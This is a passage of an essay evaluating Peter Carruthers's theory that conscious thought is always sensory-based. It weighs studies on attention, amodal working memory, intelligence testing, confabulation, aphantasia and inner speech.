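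Phylactou and colleagues describe an ideal experiment, which would shut down visual cortex completely during the delay and turn it back on for the test. Nobody can do this, and even if someone could and people forgot the tilt, the result would show only that visual cortex is necessary for remembering a tilt. Carruthers's theory requires the much stronger claim that people cannot consciously hold anything in mind, however abstract, without using a sensory area.

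### Attention outside the sensory areas

Beninger's evidence against Carruthers's third premise, about where attention acts, comes mainly from two brain-imaging studies.

In the first experiment, by Lau and colleagues (2004), people pressed a button whenever they felt like it while watching a light move around a clock face. On some trials they reported where the light was when they first felt the intention to press, and on others where it was when they moved. Attending to the intention produced more activity in the *pre-supplementary motor area* (pre-SMA), a region of the frontal lobe involved in preparing actions, than attending to the movement did. Activity in the pre-SMA also became more closely linked with activity in the dorsal prefrontal cortex, which may help to direct attention. The extra activity could not have come from preparing the movement, since people prepared and made the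 same movement on both kinds of trial.

This looks like attention to an intention, which should be impossible on Carruthers's theory. But he could reply that people noticed an urge to move or an anticipation of how the movement would feel, and he already counts such predictions as sensory. The extra activity might also come from judging when the intention began. The study therefore gives some evidence that attention can act outside sensory areas, but it does not show that the brain broadcast an amodal intention.

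In the second study, by Ester and colleagues (2016), people watched a flickering grating for changes in either its tilt or its brightness. The researchers could decode the tilt from visual, parietal and frontal areas. When people attended to the tilt, the signal became stronger at several frontal and parietal sites that Carruthers would not count as mid-level. Beninger accepts that people were still attending to something sensory, because tilt is a visual feature, but argues that the result disproves the claim that attention affects only sensory areas.

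That seems too strong. If attention boosts the tilt signal in visual cortex and the brain then broadcasts it, the frontal lobe should receive a stronger signal too. Carruthers's theory would predict this result, which also fits Wu's suggestion that sensory areas relay attentional signals to other regions. To count against Carruthers, a study would have to show that attention acted directly on the frontal areas. Beninger thinks Lau's study may have found this, since the prefrontal cortex has direct connections to the pre-SMA. He admits there are few studies of this kind, but says this is because researchers have rarely looked.

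### Memories that belong to no one sense

Beninger's stronger evidence comes from a memory experiment by Andreas Nieder (2012). Monkeys saw one to four dots or heard one to four tones. After a delay, they had to indicate whether a new set of dots matched the number they remembered, and they were right about 90 per cent of the time. During the delay, some neurons in the prefrontal cortex fired most for one item, others for two, and so on. These neurons responded to the same number whether the monkey had seen or heard it.

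Vergara and colleagues (2016) found something similar for frequency. Monkeys compared two series of pulses, three seconds apart, each made up of either sounds or vibrations against the skin. Many of the 205 neurons recorded in the pre-SMA fired at a rate that tracked the remembered frequency, and did so in the same way for sound and touch. Bancroft and colleagues cite related work in people, in which researchers decoded remembered frequencies from electrical activity over the frontal lobe and found a similar code for vibrations, tones and flickering lights. They also cite work on monkeys in which the primary touch area did not keep a record of the vibration throughout the delay.

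The third experiment that Beninger describes, by Lee, Kravitz and Baker (2013), compared two kinds of memory for the same pictures. People saw an object, such as a clock or a motorcycle, and remembered it for a few seconds. In one task, they judged whether a fragment came from that object, so they had to remember what it looked like. In the other, they judged whether a whole object was of the same kind, so they only had to remember the category. When people had to remember the appearance, the researchers could decode the object from activity in part of the fusiform gyrus but not in prefrontal cortex. When they had to remember the category, the reverse was true.

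Carruthers could reply that the frontal activity isn't part of the content of working memory and only helps to steer activity in sensory areas. Beninger considers this reply ad hoc, because Lau's study suggests that attention can affect the pre-SMA, just as it affects areas whose activity Carruthers does count as content. He adds that the frontal lobe contains many of the hubs of the global workspace, so representations there are well placed to be broadcast. He also notes that in Lee's category task, the visual areas contained no detectable information about the object for the frontal lobe to steer.

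The last answer is the most persuasive, because Carruthers's theory predicts that some sensory area must carry the content. But there are two possible replies. First, scanners can miss a memory that is there. In *Interactive shape and color representation in visual working memory for colored objects*, researchers decoded the shapes of remembered objects during the delay but, apart from traces in a few areas, could not decode their colours. Second, people might have remembered the category by silently repeating "clock". That would be inner speech, which Carruthers counts as sensory, and researchers would need to look for it in areas that process sound rather than in visual cortex.

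Monkeys can't silently repeat a number, so this reply doesn't work for Nieder's experiment. A monkey might instead turn the tones into an image of dots, since the test always used dots, and recordings from the frontal lobe alone cannot rule this out. That explanation is more awkward for Vergara's task, where the second series could be either sounds or vibrations. The monkey would need an image that it could compare with both, so a shared amodal code is the simpler explanation.

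Beninger concludes that working memory can use both sensory and non-sensory representations, depending on what a person needs to remember. This "multi-level" account fits the experiments better than the claim that working memory is always sensory-based. However, a remembered number or frequency is not a propositional attitude, such as a judgment, goal or decision. Even if working memory can hold non-sensory contents, it remains to be shown that it can hold propositional attitudes.

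### Whether working memory is always conscious

Carruthers also holds that the contents of working memory are always conscious. Beninger thinks they can drop out of consciousness and return when needed. He cites a study by Jantz and colleagues (2014), who asked people to remember digits for 11 seconds and press a button whenever they noticed an image of them. People pressed it about five times on average when remembering two digits and nearly seven times when remembering six. Beninger argues that the imagery would have been continuous if all the digits had been conscious throughout.

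People may even be able to remember something they never consciously saw. In *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2017) flashed a square in one of 20 positions and then masked it. After a delay of up to four seconds, people had to say where it had been, guessing if necessary, and rate how clearly they had seen it. When they said they had not seen it at all, they still chose the right position 22 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance. A visible distractor during the delay made no difference.

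On these trials, people reported not seeing the square, and their brain activity lacked the sustained signals that accompanied conscious memory. If they had in fact seen the square faintly, or had guessed its position immediately and consciously remembered the guess, their brain activity should have resembled the activity when they saw the square. Trübutschek and colleagues proposed that temporary changes in the connections between neurons had stored the position without continuous firing.

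Persuh and colleagues (2018), in *Working Memory and Consciousness*, were not convinced, because they distrust people's own ratings of what they saw. They also argue that working memory must make information available for use, whereas the unseen square might only have biased people towards the right answer. Trübutschek and colleagues addressed the second objection in a later experiment, described in *Make the Unconscious Explicit to Boost the Science of Consciousness*. They asked people to mentally rotate the remembered position clockwise or anticlockwise, and people again did better than chance with squares they said they had not seen. Beninger points out that participants could have consciously guessed the original position at the end of the delay and rotated that guess, and he thinks the question is still open.

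If unconscious working memory exists, Carruthers could say that only what the brain is currently broadcasting counts as working memory, but he would then have to explain how information that isn't being broadcast remains available for a task. His claim that conscious thought is sensory-based would still stand, since people in these experiments remembered the position of a shape shown on a screen.

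## Evidence from intelligence tests, reasoning and self-report

The experiments on monkeys suggest that a brain can hold a number or a frequency in amodal form. People might also have a second workspace, alongside the sensory one, where judgments, goals and decisions are conscious without any sensory involvement. Carruthers rejects this hypothesis because he thinks it leads to two false predictions. The first is that intelligence tests should pick up differences in ability that sensory working memory cannot explain, since some people's amodal workspaces would presumably work better than others'. The second is that people should know their own attitudes directly, because the attitudes would be in the workspace, ready to report.

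### How much of intelligence is left to explain

The tests measure *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. In a typical item, a person works out which piece completes an abstract pattern. People who do well on one such test tend to do well on others, and *fluid g* is the statistical factor the tests share.

In another of his 2015 blog posts, *Working memory and fluid g*, Carruthers wrote that variance in working memory overlaps with variance in fluid g "somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9". He gave the same range for sensory discrimination, which researchers test by, for example, asking people to order colour chips by shade or tones by pitch. He concluded that there was "no variance in general intelligence remaining to be explained" by an amodal workspace.

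These figures are correlations, although the word "overlaps" makes them sound like proportions of shared variance. Tsukahara, Harrison and colleagues (2020), in *Attention control*, give typical correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between working memory and fluid intelligence, and report correlations of 0.61 to 0.95 between sensory discrimination and general intelligence. The variance two abilities share is the square of their correlation, so a correlation of 0.6 means they share 36 per cent of their variance, and one of 0.9 means 81 per cent. On Carruthers's figures, working memory leaves between 19 and 64 per cent of the variance in fluid g unexplained.

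Even these correlations are higher than those between individual tests, because researchers give people several tests of each ability and estimate what the tests have in common, which removes much of the measurement error. A single cognitive task typically shares only about 10 per cent of its variance with an intelligence test, according to *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*.

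Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, review three analyses of earlier studies, which found correlations of 0.48, 0.72 and 0.85 between working memory capacity and fluid intelligence. They estimate that the two share about 50 to 60 per cent of their variance once measurement error is removed. They also point out that some of the highest estimates, from a well-known 1990 paper, came from studies that used arithmetic to test both abilities, so people who were good at arithmetic would have done well on both.

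Researchers still disagree about how strongly working memory is related to fluid intelligence. Burgoyne, Frank and Macnamara (2025), in *Complex span and the n‑back lack convergent validity*, defend an analysis of 1,272 people who took two kinds of working memory test. In *complex span* tests, people remember a series of items and do another task between items. In *n-back* tests, they watch a stream of items and say whether each one matches the item a set number of places earlier. Together, the two kinds of test explained 68 per cent of the variance in fluid intelligence: 30 per cent was shared by both, 24 per cent was unique to the n-back and 14 per cent was unique to complex span.

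Wilhelm, Thelen and Schmiedek reanalysed the same data with a single working memory factor, and it explained 94 per cent. Burgoyne and colleagues object that their critics chose some details of this model inconsistently and to fit the data. If the critics are right, Carruthers's argument is much stronger, because working memory leaves almost nothing unexplained. But most earlier estimates are closer to Burgoyne's.

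Unexplained variance could come from many sources other than an amodal workspace, so it is not evidence for one. Of these, Carruthers thought only processing speed had robust support. However, *What's So Special About Working Memory?*, a study of 383 people, found that *secondary memory*, the ability to search for and retrieve stored information, predicted fluid intelligence better than working memory did. Once the researchers took secondary memory into account, working memory did not significantly improve the prediction. Carruthers could accept this, because in his theory unconscious searches of memory supply much of what enters the conscious stream.

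Correlations also don't show whether working memory makes people better at reasoning. To test this, Hagemann and colleagues had 60 people solve abstract pattern puzzles while doing a second task that occupied some part of working memory. Occupying the part that controls attention lowered their scores and explained 15 per cent of the variance in them. In a second study, the same interference explained 40 per cent of the variance in working memory tests. Working memory therefore seems to contribute to reasoning, but Hagemann and colleagues conclude that other things must contribute too. These percentages measure the effect of one kind of interference on performance, so they don't estimate how much of the variation between people is due to working memory.

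### Whether more sensory tests do as well

Carruthers anticipated the objection that ordinary tests of working memory might also measure the amodal workspace, since they often use words and numbers. If so, he argued, tests that relied more on the senses should predict fluid g less well. He thought the evidence showed that they predict it at least as well.

Beninger replies to this argument, which he calls the "missing variance" objection. In the book, Carruthers relies on five studies that used a *symmetry-span* test, in which people remember the positions of coloured squares in a grid while judging whether other patterns are symmetrical. Scores on this test correlated with fluid g as strongly as scores on tests using words, letters or numbers did. But Beninger points out that people could remember the squares as abstract coordinates, such as "column one, row three", without forming a visual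 image. Carruthers answers that the test is at least less conceptual than the others. This answer doesn't settle the matter, because a representation of quantity or position could be amodal without involving concepts.

Beninger also argues that the two kinds of test might predict fluid g equally well because both depend on controlling attention. Carruthers thinks sensory and non-sensory attention would use different neural pathways, so people should still differ in the non-sensory kind. But if the pathways mostly overlap, the difference could be too small for these studies to detect. Beninger's "multi-level" account makes this overlap more likely because it has only one working memory.

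Tests of fine sensory detail offer a better check, because such detail is hard to put into words or coordinates. Carroll and Bright (2016), in *Involvement of Spearman's g in conceptualisation versus execution of complex tasks*, cite an experiment on visual memory by Fukuda and colleagues (2010). The number of items people could hold in mind correlated highly with fluid intelligence, but how precisely they remembered them was largely unrelated to it. *Development of visual working memory precision in childhood*, however, reports that precision explained about 12.6 per cent of the variance in estimated IQ among children aged 7 to 13. Neither result fits easily with the claim that the most sensory tests predict intelligence as well as any others.

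Carruthers's other source of evidence is sensory discrimination, which is strongly linked with intelligence. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported an almost perfect correlation between the two in 1904. Tsukahara and colleagues tried to explain the link by testing 331 people on comparisons of line length, circle size, loudness and pitch, along with tests of fluid intelligence, working memory and attention control. Fluid intelligence accounted for 62.4 per cent of the variance in discrimination. When they added attention control to the model, fluid intelligence no longer had a significant direct relationship with discrimination.

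One of the three attention tests dominated this study's measure of attention control, but the researchers found the same pattern in a second study with better tests. The results suggest that people who discriminate well also reason well because both tasks require them to keep their attention on what matters. Carruthers could say that this is the sensory attention his theory describes, but the correlations cannot show whether the same attention also selects amodal thoughts.

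Other researchers explain the link between working memory and intelligence differently. Lee (2026) reviews the case that working memory tests mainly measure attention control rather than storage. Burgoyne and colleagues think that people also need to let go of outdated information, such as a solution they have already ruled out, and that this may be why the n-back predicts fluid intelligence so well. Carroll and Bright describe a study in which storage accounted for 70 per cent of the variance in fluid intelligence and attention control explained no more of it. None of these explanations requires a second workspace or requires the contents of working memory to be sensory.

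### Why some people reason better than others

Carruthers also appeals to research on slow, reflective reasoning, where an amodal (non-sensory) workspace should matter most. In *System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)*, he reports that the psychologist Keith Stanovich traces differences in reasoning ability to fluid general intelligence (fluid g), how inclined people are to stop and reflect when they meet a problem, and "mindware", the rules and procedures of reasoning they have learned, such as their times tables.

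Mindware can be good or bad. Someone facing a difficult decision might have learned to sleep on it, or to consult the entrails of a chicken. Carruthers therefore thinks that the quality of reflective reasoning depends partly on what a culture teaches, and rejects the idea that such reasoning is correct by nature. This plausibly explains why reflection sometimes leads people astray, and it does not require conscious attitudes.

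However, the list cannot rule out an amodal workspace, because it includes fluid g, and an amodal workspace might be part of what makes people good at tests of fluid g. More generally, studies of individual differences can only detect things that differ between people. Almost everyone has two legs, so the number of legs explains very little about who runs fastest, even though people need legs to run. An amodal workspace that worked about equally well in everyone would be just as hard to detect. Carruthers can fairly reply that most mental abilities vary, so this one probably would too.

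### Mistakes about our own attitudes

Carruthers writes in the book that if attitudes could enter working memory, it should be "trivially easy" for people to know what their attitudes were. His *interpretive sensory-access* (ISA) theory denies that it is this easy. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), he argues that people understand both themselves and others through a single "mindreading" faculty, which receives only sensory evidence. People have more evidence about themselves, because they can hear their own inner speech and see their own mental images, but they have to interpret it just as they interpret evidence about others.

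Much of the evidence for this theory comes from *confabulation*, in which people sincerely give a false account of their own minds. Carruthers's main example is a set of experiments in which students write an essay arguing for something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenters lead some students to feel that they have little choice, perhaps by reminding them that they have already agreed to take part. The others sign a statement that they are taking part freely. Both groups produce equally good arguments. According to Carruthers, when everyone then answers a questionnaire about tuition fees, only the students who felt free to refuse report a changed attitude, and some even say they support the increase.

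Carruthers thinks these students have not changed their minds. They feel bad about freely arguing for something harmful. When they read the questionnaire, they imagine giving various answers and choose the one that makes them feel better. They then hear themselves give that answer and take it as a sign of what they believe. If they had direct access to their real belief, they would know they were lying, which should make them feel worse.

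In a comment on the article, the philosopher Dominic Murphy objected that writing the essay might really have changed the students' beliefs. People change their minds for all sorts of irrational reasons, and the students could have reported their new beliefs accurately. Carruthers replied that students use whichever way of feeling better the experimenters offer first. If they are first asked how important tuition fees are, they say the issue is unimportant, although they had rated it important weeks earlier. They then report the same opposition to the increase as before. This suggests that the essay alone does not change their beliefs, though answering the questionnaire still might.

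A large replication has since cast doubt on the experiment. Vaidis, Sleegers and van Leeuwen (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, found that people who felt free to refuse did not change their attitudes more than those who felt they had little choice. Carruthers's explanation depends on choice making a difference, because people should feel bad only about what they think they chose to do. People who argued against their own views did end up with different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral essay, but this could mean that some of them persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments.

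Another of Carruthers's examples is a 1980 experiment that Beninger describes. People listened to a radio broadcast while either nodding or shaking their heads, and those who nodded agreed with it more. Carruthers thinks they used their head movements as evidence of what they believed. But nodding might have made them more receptive to what they heard, in which case they were right about their attitudes and wrong only about the cause.

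### What such mistakes leave open

Even clear cases of confabulation would not show that people always have to interpret themselves. The philosopher Georges Rey compares these mistakes to inattentional blindness: people who misreport an attitude may still be able to introspect, just as people who fail to notice something in plain view can still see. Rey proposes that the brain attaches tags to some of its representations, much as a computer labels files ".doc" or ".jpg", and that people can use these tags to tell whether they are hoping, doubting or judging. In his view, people sometimes ignore the tags because they are distracted or have a motive to deceive themselves.

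Carruthers replies that Rey's theory can accommodate confabulation but does not predict when it will happen. The ISA theory predicts that people will make mistakes about themselves whenever the available cues would also mislead them about someone else. This is an advantage if the pattern holds. But experimenters set up these situations to mislead people, so the results are weak evidence of how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Carruthers calls it an open empirical question whether people are more reliable about their own attitudes than about other people's.

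Rey's best counterexample is someone lying awake with an ache in one leg, a jingle in their head and fleeting images of Paris. There is no behaviour to interpret, and the images seem to come at random. Yet the person may be quite sure that they are looking forward to Paris and resent a neighbour. Carruthers compares this to a telephone call, in which we can hear that a friend is afraid or doubtful without seeing what they are doing. The comparison works well for inner speech, but less well for a stray image of Paris, which could accompany a hope, a memory or a regret.

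Carruthers's evidence includes research on autism. If people use the same faculty to interpret themselves and others, those who find it hard to recognise other people's attitudes should find it equally hard to recognise their own. However, someone who had trouble with the concept of belief could do badly on both tasks even if they had direct access to their own beliefs, so parallel difficulties would fit the ISA theory without ruling out its rivals. If Peters is right, even a correct ISA theory would be compatible with an amodal workspace.

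### Thoughts without words or pictures

Some people say that they have conscious thoughts without words or images. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt calls this *unsymbolized thinking*. He gives people a beeper that goes off at random moments, and they note what they were experiencing just before the beep. He then interviews them about it in detail. In a 2008 study of 30 students by Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey, 22 per cent of the samples included unsymbolized thinking.

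On the ISA theory, people could arrive at such reports by interpreting themselves too quickly to notice. A shopper who hears the beep while looking at a box of cereal might infer that they were wondering whether to buy it. Hurlburt's method reduces the risk of forgetting, but it cannot show whether a person observed a thought or inferred it.

The reader with aphantasia who wrote to Carruthers about imagining dragons made a similar report. Carruthers suggested that the reader had imagery without noticing it, and also proposed a test in the comments on *The sensory-based theory of conscious thinking*. Someone who really could not imagine touch should be unable to compare two strokes on the arm a few seconds apart, because the comparison requires remembering how the first one felt. The reader replied that they could tell which stroke lasted longer, but did so by taking "the measure" of each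 as it happened. The test therefore cannot settle the matter, since a person might remember the duration in an amodal form.

Memory experiments have the same difficulty. In a 2018 study by Jacobs and colleagues, which Beninger discusses, a person with aphantasia saw a simple shape and, four seconds later, a dot, and had to say whether the dot fell inside the shape's former outline. They were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for people with ordinary imagery. Beninger suggests that the person with aphantasia remembered the shape in an abstract spatial code, but they might instead have had an image without noticing it.

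Brain scans can test for unnoticed imagery more directly. In a 2025 study in *Current Biology* by Shuai Chang and colleagues, people with and without aphantasia tried to visualise patterns. A computer program could identify the pattern from activity in the primary visual cortex equally well in both groups. This gives Carruthers some support, because it shows that a sensory area can carry information about something a person says they cannot picture. But the activity resembled that involved in seeing the pattern only in people with ordinary imagery. In people with aphantasia, the information may have been in a less sensory form, and it is doubtful whether Carruthers should count it as imagery.

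Many people with aphantasia have inner speech, which is enough to make their conscious thoughts sensory-based on Carruthers's theory, so people who lack inner speech are important too. In 2024, Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little inner speech were worse at remembering words and judging rhymes, but no worse at switching between tasks. Their reports evidently reflected a real difference in how they did some tasks. But they might have used visual images instead, or had more inner speech than they realised. A harder case for Carruthers would be someone who reported no imagery of any kind but could still reason consciously about abstract problems, and whose brain scans showed no trace of what they were thinking about in any sensory area.
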